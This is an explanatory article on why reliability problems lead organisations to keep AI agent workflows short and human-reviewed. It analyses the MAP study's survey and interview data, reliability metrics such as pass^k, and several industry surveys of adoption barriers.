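# Reliability as a barrier to adopting AI agents, and why teams keep agent workflows short and reviewed

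## What is an AI agent, and what does it mean for one to be reliable?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out several actions, usually through software tools, to reach a goal. An ordinary chatbot only replies to text with text, while an agent running on the same model can also search a database, run a program, fill in a form or send a message, and it chooses each action based on the result of the last one. Organisations use agents for work such as software maintenance, customer care and insurance paperwork, mostly for short tasks and with a person checking the result. *Measuring Agents in Production* (MAP), a survey and interview study by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), reports that the people who build these agents name reliability as their main difficulty. How far that difficulty explains the short tasks and the checking depends partly on what "agent",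 "reliable" and "autonomous" mean, and people in the field use all three words loosely.

### Steps, workflows and open-ended agents

An agent works in a loop. The model receives a goal and a description of the tools it may use, then decides on an action. The surrounding software carries out the action and returns the result to the model as new input. Each cycle is called a step. The loop ends when the model judges that the goal has been reached, when it reaches a limit set by the developers, such as a maximum number of steps, or when it pauses for a person. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, emphasizes the importance of the results returned by tools and programs, because they are the agent's evidence of whether its last action worked.

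In a structured workflow, people fix the sequence of tasks in advance, and a model works inside each task. One organisation in the MAP study used this approach to prepare requests for insurance approval. For example, a clinic may have to show that a patient's policy covers a scan and that the patient needs it before the insurer will pay. The agent looks up coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. During the coverage lookup, it might query the insurer's database, find two policies under the same name, and make a second query to determine which one applies. The model chooses these queries, but it cannot skip the necessity review or add a fourth task.

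An open-ended agent plans its own steps and decides when it has finished. Given the same scan and told only to prepare the request for approval, it might start with the doctor's notes, discover that the patient changed insurer last month, look up the new insurer's criteria, search the records for an earlier course of physiotherapy that those criteria require, and draft a covering letter. For the next patient, it might do these things in another order or leave one out. This freedom is useful when nobody can foresee what a case will require, but it makes errors harder to find. In the workflow, developers can put a test between the coverage lookup and the necessity review, and if the result is wrong, they know which task to inspect. The open-ended agent has no fixed sequence in which to place such tests, and its decision that the request is complete may itself be wrong. Anthropic recommends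 workflows where the task is well defined and consistency matters, and open-ended agents where developers cannot predict the number of steps, but warns that open-ended agents cost more and let errors compound.

Not everyone would call both of these systems agents. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find no standard definition and trace the inconsistent usage back to the 1970s. They note that OpenAI defines agents by their ability to accomplish tasks independently, while Anthropic requires that the model direct its own process. Under Anthropic's definition, the fixed insurance sequence is a workflow, not an agent. But to count agents in its own traffic, Anthropic used a much wider definition that includes any AI system with tools for acting. The MAP survey covered systems that respondents would personally describe as agents, agentic systems or assistants. Estimates of how many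 firms "use agents" can therefore vary a good deal with the definition alone. Here, "agent" covers structured workflows as well as open-ended systems, provided the model chooses actions along the way.

### Capability and reliability

Capability is what an agent can do at least some of the time, and developers usually measure it as average success on a set of tasks. Reliability is how consistently an agent behaves correctly across repeated runs, changed conditions and time. A capable agent can be unreliable because a language model's output varies from run to run, so the agent can complete a request correctly in the morning and fail on the same request in the afternoon.

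Suppose a clinic tests two agents on 100 past insurance requests, running each request many times. Agent A succeeds 80% of the time on each request, while Agent B always succeeds on 80 of the requests and always fails on the other 20, so both average 80%. If B's failures turn out to be the requests that involve two insurers, the clinic can send those to its staff and give B the rest. With Agent A, any request has a one-in-five chance of failure, so somebody has to check every one. The first criticism of average scores in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is that accuracy cannot distinguish predictable failure on particular tasks from random failure at the same rate.

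B's advantage depends on the clinic knowing which kinds of requests B fails on. If the 20 bad requests have nothing visible in common, the clinic can't predict B's result on a new request any better than A's. Testing can still help, because one run of B on a request shows how B will always handle it, while one run of A shows little about how A will handle it next time.

Two measures quantify the difference between agents A and B. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k tries at a task succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k tries succeed. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. For agent A, with p = 0.8 and k = 5, pass@k is 1 − 0.2^5, or 99.97%, and pass^k is 0.8^5, or 33%. Agent B's results do not vary between tries, so both of its figures are 80% for any k.

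| Measure | Agent A: succeeds on 80% of runs of every task | Agent B: always succeeds on 80% of tasks, never on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 99.97% | 80% |
| pass^5 | 33% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.36 | 1.00 |

Real agents fall between these two extremes, with some tasks they always complete, some they never complete, and some they complete only on some attempts. An average success rate of 80% is therefore compatible with any pass^5 from 33% to 80%, so the average alone isn't enough to calculate pass^5.

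The measure pass@k makes sense for code generation, where it originated, because a programmer with automatic tests can let an agent try five times, run the tests on each attempt and keep one that passes. In that setting agent A is the better choice, since retrying can fix its failures but never B's. The measure pass^k comes from *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop or an airline under the company's rules. No test picks out the good conversation there, and each customer gets only one. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same distinction between tools for which one success is enough and agents that must behave the same way every time. Insurance approval resembles customer service in this respect. Pan and colleagues found that a team automating this work learns of a mistake only through a delayed approval or a financial loss,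 by which time a second try is of little use.

In practice, testers do not know p and have to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If c out of n runs of a task succeeded, the *τ-bench* method computes the share of possible groups of k runs that contain only successes, then averages that share over all tasks. With eight successes in ten runs, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only successes, or 22%. Raising the observed 80% to the fifth power would give 33%. This calculation is exact when 80% is the true rate, as assumed for agent A, but with observed rates its results are too high on average, because lucky samples raise the fifth power by more than unlucky samples lower it.

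*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, draws this contrast by measuring capability as average success over all runs and reliability as the share of tasks on which every run succeeds. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of analytical tasks with several stages, shows how large the gap between capability and reliability can be. On one group of 48 tasks, an agent running on the model GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 26 tasks (54%) and in all three on 15 (31%), so the outcome varied between attempts on 11 tasks. On a second group of 18 tasks, the same agent never succeeded, so both measures were zero and there was no gap.

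As that last result shows, a consistent agent is not necessarily reliable. Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency by computing (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the agent's success rate, and averaging over tasks. A task scores 0 if the agent succeeds half the time and 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, which is why agent B gets a perfect score in the table. The measure is useful for comparing agents independently of their capability, but an agent that botched every request in the same way would also get a perfect score, and no clinic would call it reliable. Deciding what work to hand over requires a measure of consistent success, which pass^k provides and outcome consistency alone does not.

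Consistency across repeated runs under identical conditions is one of four dimensions of reliability in a scheme that Rabanser and colleagues took from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people. The other three are robustness, predictability and safety. Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions change, such as when a database returns its columns in a new order, a tool times out, or a user words the same request differently. They measure it as the success rate under the changed conditions divided by the ordinary success rate, capped at 1. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results, so that it is right on about 80% of the requests where it claims 80% confidence. A predictable agent would be valuable to the clinic even if it failed often, because staff could take over the doubtful cases. Safety, in their narrow sense,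 is how often an agent breaks its constraints and how much damage follows. They keep safety out of their overall score because an average would hide the catastrophic failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

An agent's reliability can also change over time, which a test on a single day cannot detect. Teams in the MAP study reported that a newer model could break an agent that had worked with the old one, so a clinic that measured pass^5 in spring would have to measure it again after upgrading the model.

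### What "autonomy" refers to

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They grade it by the user's role, which ranges from operator, who directs the work throughout, through collaborator, consultant and approver, to observer, who only watches. On this view autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. A weak agent running unattended on a simple job has more autonomy than a very capable one that must consult someone before every action. The definition is sensible, but in reports on how organisations use agents, "autonomy" refers to at least three different things.

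One measure is the number of steps an agent takes between human inputs. The MAP survey measured this directly, with answers ranging from four or fewer to no limit. Some studies use time instead. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed how long the company's coding agent, Claude Code, works before it stops. The paper describes this as an imperfect proxy, since a faster model does the same work in less time.

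People also call an agent autonomous because of what it is permitted to read, change or send. Feng and colleagues would call this "agency" and treat it as a separate property from autonomy. In their example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator can run all day without supervision but still has very little power to affect anything. Cihon et al., in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, treat both as parts of autonomy but score an agent's actions and environment separately from how it is overseen.

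The remaining sense concerns human review, which is a person's check of a proposed action or finished output before it takes effect. Outsiders can easily miss this review. Anthropic acknowledges that an agent that looks autonomous in the company's traffic may have a human reviewer at a later step that the company cannot observe.

An AI agent's autonomy depends on how many steps it takes on its own, what it has permission to do, and whether anyone reviews its work. A survey that finds agents taking few steps has measured only the first. One agent handling insurance requests could take forty steps through a patient's records with read-only permission, then leave a draft for a nurse to correct and submit. Another could take three steps and file the request with the insurer itself, without review. The first is far more autonomous by step count, but the second is more autonomous in its permissions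 and lack of review, and its errors reach the insurer. A team can limit the damage from an unreliable agent by adding checkpoints, where work stops until a person or an automatic test accepts it, by withdrawing a permission, or by requiring review at the end.

### Barriers at different stages

"Barrier to adoption" is also ambiguous, because an organisation can stop at different stages. It may never try agents, perhaps because it sees no suitable task or cannot let a model near its data. It may build a prototype that works well in a demonstration but never reaches production, where the intended users rely on it for real work. Or it may have an agent in production but decline to widen its use, limiting its steps and permissions and keeping the nurse in place. Unreliability can matter at every stage. A clinic that has never tried an agent can only react to what it has heard, while one that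 abandoned a prototype has seen the failures itself, and one that runs an agent under review has found a way to use it despite them.

The evidence for each stage has to come from different people. Pan and colleagues base their main results on deployed agents, meaning those in production or in a pilot with real users. Their respondents are well placed to explain why teams closely restrict an agent once it is in use. Such a sample can provide very little evidence about organisations that gave up earlier or never began, even if every respondent ranks reliability first.

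## What did the most detailed study of deployed agents find?

For the MAP study, Pan and colleagues interviewed the teams behind 20 agents and collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents, all between April and November 2025. The researchers work at three American universities, IBM Research and the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Most of the deployed agents in the survey take ten steps or fewer before needing user input, and most respondents have people check quality. Respondents also ranked the category that contains reliability first more often than any other. The survey gives only weak support for the idea that unreliability explains the short runs and the checking, because of how two questions were worded and how few people answered them, but the interviews give stronger support.

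### How the researchers gathered their evidence

The researchers recruited interviewees first from teams they knew at large technology companies, then looked for agents in other industries, regions and sizes of company. All 20 agents had real users; 14 were in full production and six in pilots. Their jobs include processing insurance claims, answering questions for human resources departments, holding telephone conversations, searching chemical data and diagnosing software failures. Fifteen came from established companies and five from startups. Two to five researchers, none affiliated with the company, interviewed each team for 30 to 90 minutes, using a guide of 11 topics. At least three researchers then separately labelled the themes in each set of notes and settled their disagreements by discussion.

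The 47-question survey ran from late July to late October 2025. Pan and colleagues advertised it at a Berkeley conference on agents, at a meetup for people who run agents in production, in a free online course, and on LinkedIn, Discord and X. These channels mostly reach people who build agents and are interested enough to attend events about them, so a compliance officer or clinic manager would probably never have seen the survey. Most respondents who gave their role were engineers or other technical staff.

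The figure of 306 overstates the amount of evidence on deployed agents. Only 111 respondents said what stage their system had reached, and the main results use the 86 responses about deployed agents. Individual questions got fewer answers still, because every question was optional and respondents could stop after the first of the questionnaire's two parts. Among people with deployed agents, 60 answered the question about steps, which was in the first part. Only 31 answered the question about evaluation methods and 29 the one about priorities, both in the second part. The 86 responses may also come from fewer than 86 people, because the researchers invited anyone who knew several systems to submit a response for each.

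The study appeared as a preprint in December 2025 and then at ICML 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning. Pan and colleagues changed the abstract for the conference to mention the 86 practitioners with deployed systems instead of all 306. Another page on the conference's website lists the work as *Characterizing Agents in Production* and still gives 306. Both pages describe the same 20 interviews and the same percentages, so they should not count as two studies. A few secondary figures changed. For example, an early press account, The Decoder's *Corporate AI agents use simple workflows with human oversight*, reported that 73% of respondents wanted agents to increase productivity, while the conference version gives 80%. The figures for steps, evaluation and priorities are the same in both.

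The ten interviewed teams that named their models used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3, which were among the strongest available at the time. The results therefore describe what teams did with the models of mid-2025. Pan and colleagues expect some details to change and offer their findings as qualitative evidence of how teams work, not as "fixed prevalence estimates".

### The main figures

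The abstract lists the survey and interview percentages together, although they come from different groups of people. The table below separates them.

| Finding | Evidence | Count | Share | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most ten steps before user input | Survey | 41 of 60 | 68% | 56% to 79% |
| At most four steps before user input | Survey | 28 of 60 | 47% | 35% to 59% |
| Human evaluation among the methods used | Survey | 23 of 31 | 74% | 57% to 86% |
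| "Core Technical Performance" ranked first | Survey | 11 of 29 | 38% | 23% to 56% |
| Structured workflow | Interviews | 16 of 20 | 80% | none |
| No formal benchmark | Interviews | 15 of 20 | 75% | none |

We calculated the survey counts and their Wilson intervals from the published percentages and sample sizes. Each interval shows how far the true share could plausibly be from the reported one if the respondents were a random sample of all developers with deployed agents. They were not, so the real uncertainty is larger. We give no intervals for the interview figures because the researchers chose those 20 teams for variety, so percentages of them are weak evidence about agents in general.

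Some of the 16 structured workflows had more than 20 subtasks. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore freely. That agent updates programs to work with new versions of Spark, a system for processing large amounts of data. It works in a sandbox cut off from live systems, and automatic tests check its changes before they reach production.

Pan and colleagues asked respondents to select every method that gave them confidence in the quality of their system's output. The 74% is the share who selected human evaluation, not the share of agents whose work a person approves before it takes effect. Human evaluation included expert review, checking citations by hand, and deliberate attempts to make the agent fail. Expert review could mean that a hospital's doctors test each new version of an agent, or that its nurses approve every form the agent fills in. The abstract also describes the 74% as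 depending "primarily" on human evaluation, although respondents did not say which of their methods mattered most. By the published percentages, 16 of the 31 used a model judge, meaning a language model that grades another model's output, and 12 of those 16 also used human evaluation.

As the last row of the table shows, 15 of the 20 teams had no benchmark, which in this study means a set of tasks with known correct answers. This limits what anyone can learn about reliability from these teams. They relied instead on user feedback, on monitoring the agent in use, or on A/B tests, in which different users receive different versions. Benchmarks take a long time to build. One team needed months to write about 40 scenarios and six more months to reach roughly 100. Without a benchmark, a team can hardly calculate pass^5, or even a dependable average success rate, so when these developers call their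 agents unreliable, they are mostly reporting experience rather than a measured failure rate. The researchers did not audit the agents either, though they are pursuing audits as a follow-up.

### Does the survey show that reliability is the main difficulty?

Pan and colleagues conclude that reliability "remains the primary bottleneck". Their survey evidence comes from a question that asked people to sort five categories "from most to least important for ongoing development and production deployment". Of the 29 people who answered, 11 (38%) put Core Technical Performance first. Six chose Data and Model Integrity, six chose System Integration and Validation, five chose Compliance and User Trust, and one chose Transparency and Governance.

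The most important part of a developer's work isn't necessarily the most difficult. A company that makes a voice agent might call technical performance most important because callers hang up on an agent that responds badly, even if its engineers spend most of their time connecting the agent to each client's telephone system. The paper's main text stays fairly close to the question when it calls the category a "top priority", but the appendix describes the same ranking as running from most to least challenging. The Decoder then reported that respondents had ranked the category "as their biggest challenge". The question's reference to ongoing development gives the researchers' interpretation some support, because developers asked what matters most for further work on an agent that is already running are likely to think of something unfinished.

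The category is also much broader than reliability. It includes robustness, scalability, real-time responsiveness, and resource constraints such as computing power and memory. A respondent whose agent was consistent but too slow could reasonably have ranked the category first.

Other answers in the study make that less likely. Only about four of 27 respondents called slow responses a critical obstacle to deployment, while 16 called them a marginal problem. Interviewed teams said that even the most powerful models cost very little to run compared with the experts whose time the agents save. Of the 35 respondents who gave the size of their user base, 15 served only hundreds of people, a scale at which growth in traffic is seldom the hardest problem. Most of the 11 therefore probably had reliability in mind, but this is an inference, because the researchers didn't ask them to rank the four items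 within the category.

The 38% could understate concern about reliability. Data and Model Integrity includes model drift, described in the questionnaire as adapting to changes in data and in the definition of a task. System Integration and Validation includes testing an agent's behaviour before deployment. A developer who worries that an agent will get worse over time is worried about reliability, but may have ranked one of these categories first.

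With only 29 respondents, the order of the categories is also uncertain. If Core Technical Performance and Data and Model Integrity were equally popular among all developers, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 6 would still occur by chance in about a third of samples (own arithmetic). The 11 to 5 lead over Compliance and User Trust could easily be chance as well. Only the 11 to 1 lead over Transparency and Governance is too large to attribute to the small sample. The starting order of the list probably doesn't explain why Core Technical Performance came first. Respondents sorted the categories by dragging them, and some people leave such a list unchanged, but that would have favoured Data and Model Integrity, which is at the top in the printed questionnaire.

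The survey supports a weaker claim than the paper's. Technical performance was the most common first priority among a few dozen engineers with deployed agents, and reliability is the most likely reason. The survey does not show that reliability is harder to achieve than good data or integration with older software.

### What do the step counts measure?

The study's best-known result is that 68% of deployed agents run for at most ten steps. Pan and colleagues describe these as steps "before human intervention" and present the result as evidence that teams deliberately limit autonomy. In their questionnaire, they asked how many steps or cycles "can execute autonomously until user input is required".

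The survey doesn't distinguish agents that need user input because they have finished a short task from agents that are required to stop for review. Suppose an employee asks a human resources assistant how much parental leave she can take. The assistant searches the company's policies, looks up how long she has worked there, writes an answer and waits for her next message. Its developer would correctly choose "four or fewer", even though nobody checked the answer or limited the agent to four steps because more would be too risky. The developer of an insurance agent that has to halt after four steps so that a nurse can inspect its work would choose the same answer.

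The word "user" adds a smaller ambiguity. Respondents had earlier reported who or what uses their agent, and the options included other software. Roughly 7% of deployed agents serve software, so input from their "user" involves no person. Respondents also decided for themselves what counts as a step. A developer of a structured workflow could count each task in the sequence as one step, or count each of the many model calls within a task.

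The 68% figure is still useful despite these problems, because ordinary chatbots, whose users wait for each reply, are unlikely to account for most of it. Two thirds of the 53 respondents who answered a question about speed could accept a response time of minutes or more, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had agents that could work in the background while people did something else. But the share of agents that stop early because somebody decided they should is unknown, and it must be lower than 68% if even a few of the short runs are ordinary conversations.

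Where teams deliberately set limits, reliability was one of several reasons. Interviewees cited the complexity of the problem, unpredictable planning by the agent, which is a reliability problem, and latency, the time a user waits for a result. Some teams capped the number of steps or model calls specifically to keep response times down. For a voice agent, such a cap would make sense even if every step were correct, because a caller will not wait in silence while the agent looks through 30 documents. However, latency cannot explain the limits on agents that work overnight, and only five of the 20 interviewed teams needed real-time responses.

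Pan and colleagues also compared deployed agents with all the systems in their survey. Including prototypes, research projects and retired systems raised the number of answers to the step question from 60 to 89, and a larger share of agents could run for tens of steps or without any limit. They interpret this as a sign that teams explore freely at first and tighten control on the way to production. The pattern fits that account, but they compared different systems at one time and did not follow any agent from prototype to production. Perhaps agents with short tasks were more likely to reach production. If teams abandoned longer-running prototypes because of errors, instead of shortening their tasks, unreliability would still be the cause. Some of the other systems were research or teaching projects that nobody intended to deploy, so their longer runs are weak evidence of what production requires.

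### What the interviews add

The best evidence for the researchers' conclusion comes from interviews in which teams explained why they built their agents as they did, since the survey figures don't show their reasons. Pan and colleagues ask how these agents reached production if reliability is still a serious problem. Interviewees said they restrict what an agent may do and keep people close to it. They described fixing the sequence of tasks to keep control and having experts oversee the work. They also said they release agents to their own employees first, because mistakes do less harm there and somebody who can correct them is nearby. Others limit an agent's permissions or require approval for critical actions.

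The paper does not give a count of the teams that named reliability as their reason. The closest substitute is a list of three recurring patterns, with the cases in which each appeared. The researchers merged some similar cases to protect confidentiality, so the 20 agents have only 17 labels. Twelve of those labels appear in at least one pattern.

The most common pattern, with seven labels, is that a team's tests cover too few situations, so experts have to review the output while the team builds better tests. Five labels are for errors that become more frequent as tasks become more complex, especially when an agent has to combine different kinds of data. Agents for biomedical research and for analysing the safety of materials have this problem. Another five labels concern older software and its security and compliance rules, which restrict what an agent can do or where a team can use it.

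Pan and colleagues call all three patterns reliability failures, but only the second clearly describes agents that get things wrong. In the first, the team doesn't know how often its agent is wrong, so a more accurate model would give it little reason to loosen the restrictions until it could measure the improvement. For example, if an insurance agent handles 99% of requests correctly, but its developers have no test set and learn of a mistake only when a payment fails weeks later, they can't tell it from an agent that is right 90% of the time, and they would be sensible to keep the nurse.

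The exception, an agent that updates Spark programs, fits this explanation. Its developers can tell quickly and easily whether it has succeeded by checking that the updated program runs and passes its tests, and they let it explore freely inside the sandbox. This is only one case, and another team with good tests might still prefer a fixed workflow. The two problems are also connected, because inconsistency makes an agent harder to test as well as more likely to fail. Three teams struggled to include their agents in the automatic tests they already used for ordinary software, because an agent's output varies between runs and an automatic test cannot easily check whether a differently worded answer is correct.

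Pan and colleagues observe that teams often turn an existing business process into a workflow for an agent, so some of the structure may not be a response to unreliability. For example, a clinic that always checked coverage before medical necessity may give its agent the same two tasks in the same order, and staff who approved such requests before the agent arrived may keep approving them. The interviews show that concern about errors is a common reason for constraining agents, but they do not show how many of the 16 structured workflows would look different if the agents made no mistakes.

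The teams interviewed relied on better models as well as on restrictive design, though they left improving the models to the companies that make them. In their summary for general readers, Pan and colleagues write that developers overcome the reliability problem through restrictive design "rather than smarter artificial intelligence". The interviews give good support to the point about restrictive design, but the contrast with smarter models goes too far, because the same teams usually tested the strongest models they could get and chose among them by results. Seventeen of the 20 used closed models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Fourteen used models without further training and wrote instructions for them instead. Teams explained that extra training takes a lot of work, and that they would have to repeat it whenever they moved to a new version. The researchers also suggest that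 human involvement may last as a deliberate part of the design, but interviews from a single year cannot test that prediction.

### Who is missing from the study

The main analysis covers only deployed agents, so it leaves out organisations that stopped earlier. An insurer whose lawyers refused to let a model read medical records would not appear among the 86, nor would a bank that gave up on a prototype because it kept inventing account numbers. The insurer would probably have ranked compliance first and the bank reliability, so the omission could make reliability look either more or less important than it is. It is also hard to credit the restrictions with the agents' success, because the researchers have no comparison group of failed deployments. Teams whose agents failed may have used short, structured workflows too.

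By the published percentages, about 12 of 31 respondents had compared their agent with another solution, and roughly ten of those 12 preferred the agent. These developers could work around unreliability and still prefer the agent to the alternative, but developers who reached the opposite conclusion would have had little reason to keep an agent running and answer a survey about it. The interview guide did include a question about whether a team had built a prototype for production and then abandoned it, and what the critical limitations had been. However, all 20 agents that Pan and colleagues selected for their case studies were already serving users.

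## Do other surveys agree that reliability is the main barrier?

The surveys disagree. People who build agents tend to rank output quality as the main barrier, which fits the MAP study, while executives and IT leaders more often name security, missing skills or the difficulty of connecting agents to existing software. Part of the disagreement arises because at least two publishers left inaccurate or inconsistent output off their lists of possible barriers.

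LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* comes closest to MAP in both its respondents and its result. It reports 1,340 responses to a public survey that ran for two weeks in November and December 2025. Quality was the most common barrier to production, at 32%, followed by latency at 20%. Quality here means accuracy, relevance, consistency, and keeping to the right tone and the company's policies. That is closer to reliability than MAP's Core Technical Performance category, although it still includes capability. In written comments, many respondents from companies with more than 10,000 staff named hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and inconsistent output as their biggest quality problems, which suggests that they did mean reliability.

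The agreement between the LangChain and MAP surveys is weaker confirmation than it looks, because they probably reached similar people, and perhaps some of the same ones. Of LangChain's respondents, 63% work in technology and about half are at companies with fewer than 100 people. MAP also recruited online and at developer events.

Leaders of larger organisations gave other answers. In Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, a survey of technical leaders in the United States, the most common obstacle was integration with existing systems. In Dynatrace's *The pulse of agentic AI* (2026), security, privacy or compliance came first, barely ahead of the technical difficulty of managing many agents. Respondents to Camunda's *State of Agentic Orchestration & Automation* (2026) worried most about the business risk of AI that the IT department does not properly control. Security and risk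 also came first in McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026*, by a wide margin. Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* focuses on 95 leaders whose agents already serve real users, and their main difficulty varied with the amount of traffic.

Confluent's press release *AI ambitions at risk* (2026) describes the largest of these surveys. Its 4,625 IT leaders ranked four barriers almost equally, according to Help Net Security's *Most agentic AI projects in production have stalled over data problems* (2026). One was the reliability and non-determinism of language models. Non-determinism means that the same input can produce different output. Reliability also appears as a challenge in Cleanlab's much smaller survey, which is included in the comparison below.

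| Survey | What the publisher sells | Who answered | When | Barriers on the list | Top answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Tools for building, testing and monitoring agents | 1,340 engineers, product managers and executives | Nov–Dec 2025 | Included quality, latency, security and cost | Quality 32%, latency 20% |
| Anthropic, with the research firm Material | AI models and agents | Over 500 US technical leaders | Late 2025 | Included integration, costs, data and change management | Integration 46%, implementation costs 43%, data access and quality 42%, change management 39% |
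| Dynatrace | Software for monitoring computer systems | 919 senior leaders at firms with revenue of at least $100 million | Nov–Dec 2025 | Security, managing agents at scale, skills, business case, budget, resistance from staff | Security, privacy or compliance 52%, managing agents at scale 51%, skills 44% |
| Confluent | Software for moving data in real time | 4,625 IT leaders at companies with at least 500 staff | Published June 2026 | Included skills, model reliability, data and governance | Skills 69%, model reliability 68%, data 66%, governance 65% |
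| Camunda | Software for coordinating business processes | 1,150 IT and business decision-makers and software architects at organisations with at least 1,000 staff | Sept–Oct 2025 | Uncontrolled business risk, transparency, compliance, skills, bad processes, lack of added value, distrust | Uncontrolled business risk 84%, lack of transparency 80%, compliance 66% |
| Cleanlab | Software for detecting errors in AI output | 95 leaders with agents in production | Aug 2025 | Included cost, latency, reliability and accurate use of tools | Cost for small deployments, latency and reliability for busy ones |
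| McKinsey | Consulting | About 500 organisations, through staff in charge of AI governance, risk or investment | Dec 2025–Jan 2026 | Included security and risk, regulatory uncertainty and technical limitations | Security and risk, nearly two thirds |

### How the questions affect the ranking

The percentages in the table are not comparable, because some questions allowed several answers and others probably did not. Dynatrace's six barriers add up to 243%, so respondents chose about 2.4 each on average (own arithmetic). Camunda's seven add up to 417%, or more than four per respondent, and Confluent's four add up to 268%, or nearly three per IT leader. LangChain's published figures are low enough that each respondent could have chosen only one barrier. Its report calls quality the respondents' "primary blocker", but elsewhere calls it "a top barrier", so respondents may have named others too.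 Confluent's 68% for reliability therefore does not mean that its respondents were twice as concerned as LangChain's, 32% of whom named quality.

A survey's question format can change the ranking of the answers as well as their percentages. Suppose that, among 100 companies, the biggest problem is unreliable output at 40, poor data at 30 and missing skills at 30. Missing skills are also a smaller problem at the other 70, while unreliable output is no problem at the other 60. If a survey asks each company for its biggest problem, reliability comes first with 40%. If it asks them to tick every problem they have, skills come first with 100%. Both results are correct, but only the single-choice question shows each company's biggest problem, and it doesn't show how close the second was.

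A survey can also leave reliability off its list of answers. Dynatrace's list of barriers had no option for wrong or inconsistent output. Respondents could choose "other", and a rounded 0% did, but people seldom write their own answer when a listed one is close enough. Someone worried about an erratic agent could have ticked the difficulty of managing and monitoring agents instead. The same 919 people were also asked about their criteria for moving a project from pilot to production, and that list included the accuracy or reliability of AI output. It came second with 55%, behind security and data privacy with 59% and ahead of compliance with 43%. A criterion is not the same as a barrier, but the result shows that these executives do care about reliability, even though it was missing from their list of barriers.

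Camunda's list has a similar gap, and its wording is also a problem. Its top answer, chosen by 84%, was the business risk of AI in daily processes "when IT does not have appropriate controls in place". Few people would disagree that a lack of appropriate controls creates risk, and respondents could choose this answer even if their own company has good controls. The closest option to reliability, "Don't trust delegating critical tasks to AI", came last with 39%. Respondents might have chosen it because they fear errors, or because they think a person must be accountable for critical decisions.

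Agree-or-disagree questions have the opposite weakness, because respondents can agree with every concern. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of software developers, 87% agreed that they were concerned about the accuracy of information from agents, and 81% agreed that they were concerned about security and privacy. Most respondents must have agreed with both statements, and neither figure shows what keeps people from using agents. More than half also said that prices kept them from using some AI tools, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*.

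### How the respondents and publishers affect it

Developers and executives can naturally name different barriers even when they are describing the same agent. A developer who reads through its failed runs sees wrong answers, while the executive who pays for the project may see only that it is late, that the security team has not approved it, and that nobody on the staff knows how to fix it. LangChain is the only publisher in the table that surveyed both engineers and business executives about building agents, but it broke down the barriers by company size, not by role. At companies with at least 2,000 staff, quality was still the top barrier, and security replaced latency in second place with 24.9%.

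The contrast between builders and executives is only part of the explanation. Confluent's respondents were IT leaders, not the developers of a particular agent, and more than two thirds of them chose model reliability when it was an option. KBI.Media's *AI ambitions at risk* reports that 70% of Confluent's Australian respondents chose reliability, compared with 60% for data problems. Anthropic's respondents were engineering leaders and IT executives, so they had technical knowledge, yet integration came first. The available options and the company's circumstances seem to matter at least as much as the respondent's job title.

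McKinsey's result reflects its choice of respondents. They work in AI governance, risk management or investment, so they would be expected to notice risk, and nearly two thirds of them named security and risk concerns as the top barrier to scaling agents fully. When asked about specific AI risks, 74% called inaccuracy highly relevant and 72% said the same of cybersecurity. So a respondent who chose "security and risk" may have been thinking of an agent that gets things wrong, even though the option sounds as if it is about attackers. McKinsey treats the result as evidence that companies lack confidence in their ability to deploy agents safely, and contrasts this with technical limitations. That contrast is too sharp if companies lack confidence partly because the technology makes mistakes.

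The surveys also differ in how many respondents had agents running. In August 2025, Cleanlab found 95 among 1,837 respondents, or 5%. Three months later, 57% of LangChain's respondents had agents in production. Adoption cannot have grown that much in three months. LangChain's public survey attracted people who were already interested in agents, while Cleanlab admitted only respondents whose agents handled thousands of real interactions. A company that has not yet connected its first agent to its records will report different obstacles from one whose agents have been answering customers for a year.

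Nearly every publisher also found a barrier that its own products address. LangChain sells tools for testing agents and reports that quality is the biggest problem. Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, emphasises that leaders cannot see what their agents are doing. Camunda concludes that companies need to coordinate agents within their business processes. Each publisher chose the questions and which answers to put in the headline, though this doesn't mean that it made up its figures.

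Confluent's press release focuses on data infrastructure, which the company sells, and reports that 66% of IT leaders named data problems as a barrier to adopting agents. It omits the two barriers that scored higher, skills and model reliability. Help Net Security published all four figures but put data problems in its headline. According to the article, 77% of organisations with agents in production had at least one project stalled by "these challenges", which included skills and model reliability as well as data. Confluent's survey reached companies with abandoned projects, which the MAP study could not, but the published figures don't show how many of those projects failed because of the model.

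Results that go against a publisher's commercial interests deserve more weight. Confluent had no commercial reason to find that model reliability troubles slightly more companies than poor data. Anthropic reported that 43% of technical leaders struggle with implementation costs, which may include its own prices. However, it left this figure out of the foreword, where it included the lower ones for data and change management. Anthropic's top result needs some caution, because a company that sells models would prefer that the obstacles lie in its customers' systems.

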